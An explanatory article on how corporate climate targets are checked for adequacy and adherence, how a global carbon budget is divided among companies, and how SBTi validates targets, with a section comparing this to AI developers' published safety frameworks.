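# Outside checks on companies' own net-zero targets, and what they imply for AI safety frameworks

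## Whether a company's own target is enough and whether it is kept

A corporate climate target is a goal that a company sets for its own greenhouse gas emissions, most often a percentage cut by a stated year. Thousands of companies have published one, and many have also promised to reach net zero by 2050 or earlier. The company usually picks the size of the cut, the year it is measured from and the emissions it covers. Validation schemes, auditors, courts and standards committees now check some of these choices. More recently, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to publish their own promises about how they will test for severe risks and limit them.

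An imaginary company makes gas boilers. Its factories emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2019, counting the gas they burned and the electricity they bought. In 2021 the board promised a 20% cut by 2030, to 80,000 tonnes. The company replaces its furnaces, signs a contract for wind power and reports 79,000 tonnes for 2030. The following spring an auditor checks the gas bills, the meter readings and the factors used to convert cubic metres of gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide. The auditor finds a couple of small mistakes but confirms the figure, so the company has kept its promise.

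Nobody has asked how the board chose 20%. It may have worked the figure out from climate science, or it may have noticed that the old furnaces were due for replacement anyway and promised what the new ones would save. The auditor would do the same work and reach the same conclusion in both cases.

A target is adequate if keeping it would be enough for the purpose it claims to serve, and a company adheres to it by doing what it promised. A company can pass both tests, either one or neither. Suppose a rival the same size as the boiler maker promised to halve its emissions but cut them by only 35%. In 2030 it emits 65,000 tonnes against the boiler maker's 79,000. A newspaper that ranked the two by adherence alone would put the boiler maker first, although it pollutes more, and the rival's board would have a good reason to promise less next time. If the newspaper ranked them by adequacy alone,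 board members could win praise for a bold target in 2021 and be long retired when it falls due.

The two questions also call for different evidence. To check whether a company has kept its target, an auditor needs the target's text, good records, and wording precise enough that the company could break it. An auditor cannot fail a company that has undertaken to "work towards a significantly smaller footprint". To check whether the target is enough, the auditor needs a yardstick from outside the company. In climate policy that yardstick is derived from the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit for a given chance of keeping warming below a given level.

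### Checking the future and checking the past

Auditors and standards writers call a check on a record verification and a check on a forecast validation. *Net zero aligned organizations* (2026), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on which voting closed in September 2026, defines both. Verification means evaluating a statement of historical data to determine whether it is materially correct and conforms to set criteria. Validation means evaluating whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind a statement about the outcome of future activities are reasonable. Under the draft, a company that makes a net-zero claim must tell readers how any future projections in the claim were validated and how any reported data were verified.

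The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity that writes criteria for corporate climate targets and whose subsidiary validates them, makes the same distinction. Its *Key Terms*, the glossary to the second version of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, defines validation as confirming that a claim is plausible and verification as confirming that it is true.

The auditor who confirmed the boiler maker's 79,000 tonnes was doing verification. The small mistakes did not materially affect the total because they were too small to mislead anyone who relied on it.

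Validation does not always test a target's adequacy in the way that verification tests adherence to it. In 2021 a validator could have examined the company's transition plan, meaning its account of the actions, dates and money by which it would meet the target. From the furnace order, the price of the wind contract and the production forecast, the validator might have concluded that the company would very probably get to 80,000 tonnes. That would be a proper validation, but it would show only that the target was achievable, and an easy target passes this kind of test more readily than a hard one. Validation tests adequacy when the criteria come from the purpose of the target, as when a validator compares a company's cuts with an emissions pathway on which the whole economy reaches net zero by 2050. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a target is "validated" unless they know which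 criteria were used.

It also matters who did the checking. ISO distinguishes first-party checks by the company itself, second-party checks by someone with a stake in the result, such as a business in its supply chain, and third-party checks by an independent body. The draft leaves the choice to the company. A note adds that claims are likely to look more credible after a third-party check and that some jurisdictions may require one by law. In ISO's suggested wording for claims, the company states which kind it used. This is sensible, because otherwise the same claim could describe a check by an accredited verifier or one by the company's own staff.

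In accounting, assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on reported information, and it comes at two levels. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, much of it interviewing staff and comparing this year's figures with last year's, and usually concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner tests the underlying records, often visits sites and recalculates, and then states that the figures are right in all material respects, though this still isn't certainty. Both kinds appear as a signed letter at the back of a report, so a casual reader can easily mistake one for the other. For the boiler maker, either letter would give an opinion on the tonnes it reported but not on the 20%.

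### What a climate target counts

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes defined by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of carbon accounting rules. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the gas burned in the boiler maker's furnaces. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the other emissions that result from its business but come from sources belonging to others. For the boiler maker, these sources include the steel mill, the haulier and, above all, the customers who will burn gas in the boilers for years.

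Suppose the boilers the company sold in 2019 will emit 5 million tonnes over their working lives, all of which counts towards its scope 3 emissions for that year. In 2030 the company saves 21,000 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2, but if it sells 1% more boilers of the same kind than in 2019, it adds 50,000 tonnes to scope 3. Its total emissions have then gone up, even though the auditor was right about scopes 1 and 2, the only ones the promise covered.

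The size of a percentage cut also depends on the base year, the past year with which a company compares later ones. If the boiler maker's factories emitted only 85,000 tonnes in 2020, because the pandemic closed them for some weeks, then the 20% cut from 2019 is a cut of about 6% from 2020. Under ISO's draft, a company that buys or sells a division must re-evaluate its inventory and, if its own recalculation policy requires it, restate the base year. Otherwise, selling a factory would look like a cut in emissions.

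Net zero is the end point of most long-term targets. Under ISO's definition, an organization reaches net zero when it has reduced all the emissions in its inventory, including those of its value chain, to residual emissions, and carbon dioxide removals counterbalance what is left. Residual emissions are those that remain at the target date after the company has done everything technically and economically feasible to cut them. The word "economically" leaves room for argument, since a company that finds a cut too expensive has an interest in classing the emissions as residual. The draft limits this with sector pathways and a feasibility test as the date approaches, but someone still has to judge what is feasible.

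Carbon credits can also make a tally misleading. A credit is a tradable instrument representing one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, reduced or removed by a project that is usually somewhere else. The boiler maker could have kept its old furnaces, bought 20,000 credits and announced a 20% cut "net of offsets". That cut would not count under the ISO draft, which bars companies from using credits to claim progress towards their reduction targets, although they may use removal credits to counterbalance their residual emissions once they reach net zero.

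### Promises by AI developers

An AI safety framework is a policy that a developer writes and publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change between versions, describes a common design in which the developer sets capability thresholds, promises to test its models against them, and states what it will do when a model crosses one. Unlike the boiler maker, which promised to reach a number by a date, an AI developer mostly promises to respond to an event that may not happen.

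A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes the passages in which developers set their thresholds. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

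Zhu counted twelve developers with a published framework in September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In *International AI Safety Report*, an update to a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had already counted at least twelve in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also named six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework under the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments but had not yet published one.

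The developer usually judges its own compliance. Its staff run the evaluations or choose the outsiders who do, and they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. METR found something on accountability in all twelve documents, but it counted intentions to set up internal or external oversight, which is a low bar. The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. These still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority over decisions, though the institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

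Adequacy is even harder to judge from the documents. Bengio and colleagues note that the field has no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a capability to that level. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a planned response would be adequate or whether the company has kept its commitments.

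A developer can also rewrite its framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact share is uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, but most changes would still be weakenings or removals even if a fair number were miscoded.

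California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Under the statute, the framework's thresholds are still those "used by the large frontier developer", so a company can be legally required to keep a commitment whose strength it chose.

Climate promises have had outside checks for longer than AI developers' promises have, and enough of those checks have now been completed to allow some judgement of which ones worked. Whether anyone could apply the same checks to AI developers' promises depends partly on what each check was designed to test, and most test only whether a target is enough or whether it is kept, not both.

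| Case | Who does the checking | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SBTi's validation of a new target | A validation body that SBTi recognizes | Adequacy, by SBTi's criteria |
| SBTi's assessment at the end of a target's term | A validation body, using the company's own progress report, which a third party must assure for larger companies | Mainly adherence |
| Studies of targets that fell due | Researchers, from public records | Adherence |
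| The UN expert group's 2022 criteria for net-zero pledges | No appointed checker; anyone can compare a pledge with them | Mainly adequacy |
| Court rulings and consumer law | Judges and consumer authorities, usually after a complaint | Either, depending on the claim in dispute |
| Transition plan laws | Regulators, and auditors where the law calls for assurance | Parts of both, through disclosure |
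| Climate alliances | The alliance and its members | Mainly adequacy, as a condition of membership |
| Draft ISO net-zero standard | The company, a business partner or an independent body | Both |
| Scorecards for AI safety frameworks | Outside researchers and nonprofits | Mainly adequacy |
| AI laws and outside reviews of developers | Regulators and invited evaluators | Mainly adherence |

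## How a global carbon budget becomes a target for one company

To judge whether the boiler maker's 20% is enough, someone first has to work out how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit. This is easier to estimate because warming depends on the total amount emitted since the nineteenth century and hardly at all on when it was emitted. Oceans, soils and forests soon take up about half of each year's emissions, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. If emissions stopped tomorrow, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would cool the surface. They would also keep warming until they caught up with the air, which would keep the surface warm. These effects roughly cancel, so the temperature would stay close to where it was.

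Global warming rises almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. The central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds 0.45°C to the global average temperature. A tonne emitted in 2040 therefore causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted today, and the temperature keeps rising until net emissions reach zero. Most methane breaks down within a decade or two, so scientists estimate its effect separately and the budget covers only carbon dioxide.

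### How much is left

To find the carbon budget for 1.5°C, scientists start with the warming people have already caused, which averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025. They set aside another 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than CO2, such as methane and the loss of sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and become scarcer as fuels get cleaner. That leaves 0.16°C, or about 356 billion tonnes of CO2. This budget counts from the middle of the 2016 to 2025 period, and people had emitted 213 billion tonnes of it by the end of 2025. Thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks use up about 7 billion more, leaving about 136 billion. The published estimate, which uses less rounded inputs, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.

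That figure gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, put the same budget at 500 billion tonnes in its 2021 report, counting from the start of 2020. Better odds mean a smaller budget:

| Warming limit and start date | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, from 2020 (IPCC) | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
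| 1.5°C, from 2026 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7°C, from 2026 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 1.8°C, from 2026 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 |
| 2.0°C, from 2026 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

*Remaining carbon dioxide in billions of tonnes.*

The remaining carbon budget for 1.7°C is now almost exactly what the budget for 1.5°C was six years earlier. The budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C has since shrunk by 370 billion tonnes. Emissions used up about 250 billion of that. Scientists cut roughly another 100 billion after concluding that falling sulphate pollution would uncover more warming than they had thought. Newer scenarios and a slightly higher estimate of past warming account for the rest.

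According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), emissions at the current rate will use up the 50% budget in 2029 and the 83% budget before the end of 2026. The 50% budget is 130 billion tonnes, the same as a year earlier, although people emitted some 42 billion tonnes in between. The estimate of human-caused warming rose less than scientists expected, which largely made up for those emissions.

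Other estimates also change. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from an international group that tallies emissions every year, gives 150 billion tonnes. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) records that the group's previous edition gave 170 billion at even odds. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the group also raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because it now thinks cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide.

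These differences are small compared with the uncertainty that the percentages leave out. The odds in the table cover only one unknown, how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide. They assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050 and that nitrous oxide emissions fall by about a fifth. Depending on how those cuts go, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the amount left for 1.5°C at even odds. When scientists also allow for delayed warming and poorly understood feedbacks, the budget for a high chance of staying under a low temperature limit can fall below zero. Still, the budget is a physical total that people can divide, and nobody has such a total for the risks that AI safety frameworks address.

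### From the total to a pathway

A budget leaves the timing open. Emissions could stay flat for three years and then stop dead, or fall steeply at first and tail off over decades, and the total could be the same. The simplest pathway is a straight line down to zero. The emissions under that line form a triangle, so the time available is

*years to reach zero = 2 × remaining budget ÷ current annual emissions*

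If global emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year, they must reach zero in a little over six years, early in 2032, to stay within the 130 billion tonnes left for 1.5°C. The 500 billion tonnes left for 1.7°C allow almost 24 years. A straight line to zero in 2050 therefore fits an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C.

Modellers do not expect the world to reach zero by 2032. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) describes a temporary breach of 1.5°C as now "inevitable". Current pathways labelled 1.5°C exceed the limit and then come back down. According to figures from the UN's latest Emissions Gap Report, cited in German broadcaster ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), global greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040 to return warming to 1.5°C or below by the end of the century.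 If countries carried out everything they have planned, emissions would fall by at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

To bring temperatures back down, the world would have to take more carbon dioxide out of the air than it puts in. Each year, newer removal methods (those other than planting trees and the like) currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Reforestation removes far more, but it offsets only around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. Removing a tonne later may also undo slightly less warming than the tonne caused, especially after a large overshoot. A company that follows one of these pathways is relying on somebody to remove that carbon dioxide.

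Modellers also have to divide the pathway among industries. They usually look for the cheapest combination of cuts, so emissions from power stations fall early and those from cement works and aircraft fall late. Companies in the sectors that cut later benefit from this choice, though they may have had no part in it.

### From the pathway to the company

The last step is to decide each company's share of the pathway. Three rules are commonly used, and SBTi has based its criteria mainly on the first two below.

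**Equal percentage cuts.** Under absolute contraction, every company cuts by the same percentage as the world:

*company emissions in year t = company emissions in base year × (global emissions in year t ÷ global emissions in base year)*

A company that emits 100,000 tonnes in 2025 and plans to reach 10,000 tonnes in 2050 along a straight line has to cut 3,600 tonnes a year, which puts it at 82,000 tonnes in 2030. Its emissions average 55,000 tonnes a year over the 25 years, or 1.375 million tonnes in total. (Adding up the annual figures from 2026 to 2050 gives 1.33 million, because that treats each year's cut as happening all at once on 1 January.) The annual cut is always 3.6% of the 2025 level, but it becomes a larger share of what the company still emits, reaching 26% in the final year, when emissions fall from 13,600 tonnes to 10,000.

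The 82,000 tonnes in 2030 match the 18% cut in the UN pathway, if the company counts all its greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide equivalent. After that the company falls behind, which a validator who checked only the 2030 figure would miss. It emits 64,000 tonnes in 2035, when the pathway allows 55,000, and 46,000 tonnes in 2040, when the pathway allows 31,000.

The company does worse when measured against the budget. In 2025 it emitted about 2.4 millionths of the world's carbon dioxide. The same share of the 130-billion-tonne budget is about 310,000 tonnes, which the company would use up during 2029 on its straight-line path. Its total emissions to 2050 would be more than four times that share. If the whole world followed the same path, it would emit about 580 billion tonnes by 2050, which at even odds means warming would peak between 1.7°C and 1.8°C.

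The 10,000 tonnes at the end are an assumption, because climate science does not show that every company's residual emissions should be 10%. A software firm could probably go lower, while a cement works might struggle to reach 10%. The choice has a modest effect on the total to 2050, since a line ending at zero would add up to 1.25 million tonnes instead of 1.375 million. It matters more afterwards, because the company would need 10,000 tonnes of removals every year for as long as it stayed in business. If the whole world kept 10% of its 2025 emissions, it would need more than 4 billion tonnes of removals a year.

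**Convergence within an industry.** The sectoral decarbonization approach works with emissions intensity, the emissions per unit of product, such as a tonne of steel or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. All companies in a sector move towards the same intensity by 2050:

*target intensity in year t = F + (company's base-year intensity − F) × p × m*

F is the sector's intensity in 2050. The factor p is the fraction of the sector's improvement that is still to come, falling from 1 in the base year to 0 in 2050. The factor m is the company's market share in the base year divided by its market share in year t, so a company that gains market share has to improve faster.

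Suppose a sector consists of two small steel mills that each emit 100,000 tonnes in 2025. One burns coal and makes 50,000 tonnes of steel, at 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. The other melts scrap in an electric furnace and makes 200,000 tonnes of steel, at 0.5. The sector as a whole must cut its emissions by 18% by 2030 and by 90% by 2050, and output stays the same, so F is 0.08 and p is 0.8 in 2030. Absolute contraction would give both mills the same allowances, but convergence divides the total differently:

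| Mill | 2025 | 2030, equal cuts | 2030, convergence | 2050, equal cuts | 2050, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 100,000 | 82,000 | 80,800 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Scrap | 100,000 | 82,000 | 83,200 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | 164,000 | 164,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

*Tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.*

The market share factor, m, keeps the two mills' total allowance the same when customers switch from one mill to the other. If by 2030 the coal mill doubled its output and the scrap mill's output fell to 150,000 tonnes, the formula without m would let the two emit 224,000 tonnes. With m, the coal mill could emit 84,800 tonnes and the scrap mill 79,200, which again adds up to 164,000.

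The approach needs a product that companies can count in a common unit, so it suits steel and electricity companies better than a conglomerate that sells insurance and aircraft engines. It also assumes that every company can reach the common intensity, but steel mills that use coal cannot all switch to scrap, because the supply of scrap is limited.

**Cuts per unit of value added.** Value added is roughly a company's revenue minus what it pays other companies for goods and services. It allows a bank and a brewery to use the same rule:

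*company emissions in year t = base-year emissions × (value added in year t ÷ value added in base year) × (1 − r)ⁿ*

*Greenhouse gas emissions per unit of value added* (Randers, 2012) proposed that companies cut their emissions per unit of value added by 5% a year. If the world economy grew by 3.5% a year and every company complied, global emissions would fall by about 1.7% a year and halve in about 40 years. That is far too slow for the UN pathway, which at the same growth rate would need emissions per unit of value added to fall by about 7% a year until 2030.

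The result for one company depends heavily on how fast it grows. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and meets the 5% rule for five years ends at about 77,000 tonnes if it doesn't grow, but at about 125,000 if it grows by 10% a year. Prices matter too, because a mill that sold the same steel at a higher price would have more value added and so a larger allowance, even if it made the steel in the same way.

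### Whether the targets add up

Bjørn, Lloyd and Matthews (2021), in *From the Paris Agreement to corporate climate commitments*, examined whether the corporate targets set by each of seven methods would together match the global emissions allowance. They found that the total could miss the allowance, by an amount that depended on the method.

Such gaps arise when a formula's assumptions fail. Equal percentage cuts add up to the required global cut if every emitter in the base year makes them and no new emitters appear. A company founded in 2027 has no 2025 emissions to cut, so either it is allowed no emissions or its emissions are added to the total. Sector convergence adds up if the sector produces as much as the modellers forecast. If people buy more steel than forecast, every mill can meet its intensity target while the sector emits too much. The value-added rule adds up only if the economy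 grows at the assumed rate and the growth is not concentrated in heavily polluting companies.

Companies can also open a gap through their choice of base year. Suppose the company with the straight line does nothing until 2030, still emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and then draws a new line from there to 10,000 tonnes in 2050. The new target looks respectable because it has the same end point and a steeper slope, but the company will emit 1.6 million tonnes between 2025 and 2050 instead of 1.375 million. To get back to the original total, it would have to reach 10,000 tonnes a year by 2045 instead of 2050. *Measuring corporate Paris Compliance using a strict science-based approach* (Rekker and colleagues, 2022) argues for a test in which a company cannot move its starting point and has to make up later for any excess emissions.

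In practice the largest gap is probably coverage, since many emitters have no target. If companies responsible for a fifth of global emissions cut theirs by 18% and everyone else carried on as before, the world's emissions would fall by 3.6%. Analysts also cannot find the total cut by adding up published targets, because the same tonne can appear in more than one. A steel mill's scope 1 emissions are also part of the scope 3 emissions of the carmaker that buys its steel, and perhaps of the bank that lends to both. Using scope 1 alone avoids double counting, but a target that combines scopes often does not state the scope 1 part separately.

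### Who should get the remaining tonnes

Critics object that physics sets the global budget but not how it is divided among companies. Equal percentage cuts give the largest allowances to the companies that polluted most in the base year, a practice known as grandfathering. Under that rule the coal mill and the scrap mill may each emit 82,000 tonnes in 2030, although the scrap mill makes four times as much steel. A manufacturer that replaced its furnaces in 2015 gets no credit for it, while a competitor that waited starts from a higher baseline and can still make the cheap cuts.

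The same problem arises between countries. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will rise by 4.4% in India in 2026 and fall by 1.5% in the European Union. An Indian steelmaker that supplies new railways and housing would find the same percentage cut much harder to meet than a European one whose orders aren't growing, and people in Europe have been emitting on a large scale for much longer. Climate negotiators have argued for decades about whether to divide emissions by population, wealth or past responsibility. These principles were devised for countries, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to a company, which has no population and may operate in sixty countries.

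Defenders of equal percentages reply that every rule involves a judgement about who deserves what, and that if every company follows theirs, total emissions fall by the required percentage. The rule needs only one figure, which most large companies already report, so an outsider can check a target quickly. They also point out that the targets are voluntary. If a rule counted the coal mill's past against it, the mill might have to close within a few years, and its owners would then refuse to set a target. In heavy industry, where past effort matters most, companies can use sector convergence, which does leave the scrap mill better off.

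The reply is a good defence of the rule as a practical minimum, but a weaker one of calling the result "science-based", because any split of the same total adds up equally well. A rule that required the coal mill to reach 60,000 tonnes by 2030 and let the scrap mill stay slightly above 100,000 would use the same budget. Science can rule out targets that are too weak under any plausible split, and it can show that a company has applied its chosen rule correctly, but it cannot determine which rule to use. The Hague Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2024, when it held that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but declined to order a particular percentage, because it found insufficient scientific agreement on the figure for a single company.

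## How the Science Based Targets initiative validates a target

Unlike the Hague court, SBTi publishes formulas that give almost any company a percentage by which to cut its emissions, and a company that promises at least that much can get its target validated. Four organizations set SBTi up more than a decade ago: CDP, which collects environmental data from companies; the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility programme; the World Resources Institute, a research organization; and the conservation charity WWF. According to *Science Based Target initiative (SBTi)*, a guide from the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, the collaboration became a UK charity with its own board of trustees in 2023.

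*A beginner's guide to target validation* (Cochrane, 2026) reported in January that SBTi had validated targets for 10,000 companies. By June, SBTi (2026) counted more than 11,000, after record numbers of submissions in 2024 and 2025.

The charity's validation subsidiary, SBTi Services, charges companies a fee. SBTi's *Validation services*, a page for applicants, describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. SBTi Services had been running for little more than a year when Cochrane wrote. Before it started, SBTi's own validation team judged targets against SBTi's rules.

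### One target from registration to the dashboard

Suppose the boiler maker applies in 2027 under Version 2.0 of SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which takes effect on 1 February that year. The company registers on an online portal, where SBTi Services confirms that it is eligible and which rules apply to a company of its size. It can also choose to announce that it intends to set a target.

Next it draws up an inventory of its emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Say the inventory for 2026 shows 60,000 tonnes from burning gas (scope 1), 28,000 tonnes from electricity (scope 2) and 5 million tonnes from the boilers it sold that year (scope 3). Because the boiler maker counts as a large company, an accredited outside firm has to give at least limited assurance on these figures.

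The company then picks a method. Four out of five companies with approved targets have used absolute contraction, according to SBTi's *FAQs*. Version 2.0 keeps a form of it, in which emissions fall in a straight line from the base year to the residual level by 2050. If residual emissions are 10% of the 2026 level, the company has to cut 3.75% of that level a year, or almost 19% in five years. The boiler maker's old promise to cut 20% between 2019 and 2030 works out at 1.8% a year, about half that pace. A reviewer would turn it down, and this is the first time anyone outside the company has judged whether 20% is enough.

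The board approves a stronger target, and the company submits it with a list of things outside its control that could stop it from meeting it. In 2024 SBTi said it first checks that a submission is complete, then assesses it and issues either a validation report or a decision letter with feedback. If the target fails, the company can revise and resubmit it. Cochrane put the average time from start to result at 47 days, less than half what it had been in June 2024, and SBTi Services was aiming for 30. After approval, the company has six months to choose when its target appears on SBTi's public dashboard, and it must report its progress every year.

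In 2024, SBTi's *SME Terms and Conditions* listed a standard price of $9,500 for validating either near-term or net-zero targets and $14,500 for both. Small firms paid $1,250 or $2,500. Companies in developing countries with revenue under $1 billion could ask SBTi to waive the fee.

### From Version 1.3.1 to Version 2.0

SBTi published Version 2.0 in June 2026 after a revision that began in April 2024. Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, compared it with Version 1.3.1 for NewClimate Institute, a German research organization that has long assessed companies' climate plans. The main differences are these:

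| | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | A historical year | The most recent year with full data |
| Length of near-term target | 5 to 10 years | 5 years |
| Scope 1 | Cut in total emissions or in intensity, which the company can combine with scope 2 | Cut in total emissions or in intensity, or a plan to replace equipment; always separate from scope 2 |
| Scope 2 | Joint target with scope 1, or 80% renewable electricity by 2025 and 100% by 2030 | Cut in emissions, or a rising share of low-carbon electricity |
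| Scope 3 | Required if scope 3 exceeds 40% of all emissions; must cover 67% of it | Required for larger companies; must cover each category that makes up 5% or more of it, with exceptions |
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required |
| Carbon credits counted towards targets | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Version 2.0 also sorts companies into two categories. A company anywhere in the world is in Category A if it has sales of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 staff. A company whose ultimate parent is in a high-income country is also in Category A if it emits 10,000 tonnes or more in scopes 1 and 2, or passes two of three lower thresholds for sales, staff and assets. All other companies are in Category B and need no scope 3 target, no assurance of their figures and usually no published transition plan. A steelworks with sales of €400 million,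 900 staff and an ultimate parent in a lower-income country is therefore in Category B however much it emits.

**Scope 1.** The new option, which SBTi calls asset transition, suits companies whose emissions fall in steps. Suppose all of the boiler maker's 60,000 tonnes come from one furnace, and a replacement would emit 6,000. If the company replaces it at the beginning of 2038, its emissions up to 2050 add up to 792,000 tonnes, the same as under the straight line. If it waits until 2045, they add up to 1.17 million tonnes, almost 50% more. SBTi lets companies base such plans on a carbon budget, on milestones such as a last date for running old equipment, or on both. A budget would rule out the 2045 plan, but milestones alone would do so only if their dates were early enough. Companies that choose this option must publish their transition plan when they apply and also set a long-term target.

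SBTi's first draft included a stricter method, which adjusted a company's required cut for its past emissions so that it stayed within a fixed budget. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the changes between drafts, records that 47% of respondents preferred the simple straight line and 31% the budget method, which many found too complex. SBTi also calculated that the two methods give similar results when companies use a recent base year. That is true of the cuts required from now on, but a recent base year also leaves out of the calculation any excess emissions from before it.

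**Scope 2.** A company can meet a target for its share of low-carbon electricity while its emissions rise. If its electricity use grows by 20% a year, it will use about two and a half times as much after five years. Even if the low-carbon share rose from 50% to 70% in that time, its use of other electricity would grow by about half. SBTi therefore requires an emissions target from Category A companies that expect their electricity use to grow by more than 20% a year.

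SBTi also dropped a stricter draft rule on matching electricity use with clean power. Under annual matching, a company can buy enough solar power over a year to equal its total use and still run on gas-fired electricity every night. The second draft would have required large users to match half of their consumption hour by hour from 2030, and more later. More than two-thirds of those who commented on the rule had concerns, mostly about cost and missing tools. In the final version, large users only have to report how much of their consumption is matched hourly, and companies that reach certain levels of hourly matching can apply for recognition.

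SBTi called the old 67% coverage rule for scope 3 emissions arbitrary and said it had often led companies to choose the emissions that were easiest to cut. It estimated that the new 5% rule would cover more than 90% of scope 3 emissions on average, but it made that estimate before adding a list of permitted exclusions, such as staff commuting and franchises whose energy use the company cannot influence.

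The boiler maker's target has to cover the boilers it sells, since they account for nearly all its scope 3 emissions, but it can choose how. It could promise to cut those emissions by about 19% in five years, on the same straight line as before. It could promise that more of its customers, by revenue, will have acceptable climate targets of their own. Or it could promise that heat pumps will make up a larger share of its sales. Suppose it now sells 100,000 heating units a year, 10% of them heat pumps. If it later sells 150,000 units, 30% of them heat pumps, it will have tripled the share, but its gas boiler sales will have risen from 90,000 to 105,000.

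If the company can show that none of the options for sold products is reasonable for it, it can tackle the same amount of emissions in another part of its value chain. It can also apply for an exception, which replaces the near-term target with a target for 2050, a plan with milestones, and yearly reports.

**Net zero.** Version 2.0 of SBTi's Corporate Net-Zero Standard no longer requires companies to promise net zero, as the earlier version did. Hans and Mooldijk describe this as SBTi making a requirement optional. SBTi says little has changed, because Version 2.0 also replaces a separate set of near-term criteria, under which companies never needed a net-zero target. SBTi is right about those criteria, and its 2024 price list shows that companies could already buy validation of a near-term target alone.

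SBTi also dropped a draft rule that would have required companies to state a net-zero ambition publicly before validation. In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure of such ambitions, but lawyers warned that companies without a plan to back them up could face greenwashing claims. A company's board must now approve its targets and take responsibility for them.

SBTi's documents give different dates for when Version 1 closes. Version 2.0 gives the end of 2027. Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, published on SBTi's website the same day as the standard, gives 31 January 2028, a year after the new version takes effect. The one-month difference matters little to most applicants, but a company that plans to submit in January 2028 should ask SBTi which date applies. Either way, the dashboard will show targets validated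 under both versions for years.

### Limits that SBTi states itself

Neither SBTi nor its validators verify the emissions data that companies submit. The company and any firm that gave assurance on the figures remain responsible for them. An error in the base year can greatly change how much a company has to cut. If the boiler maker reported 66,000 tonnes for its factories when the true figure was 60,000, the straight line would allow it 53,625 tonnes after five years. It would then have to cut its real emissions by about 11%, although its published target would still be 19%. Under Version 1 a company could apply without any outside check on its inventory, and Category B companies still can.

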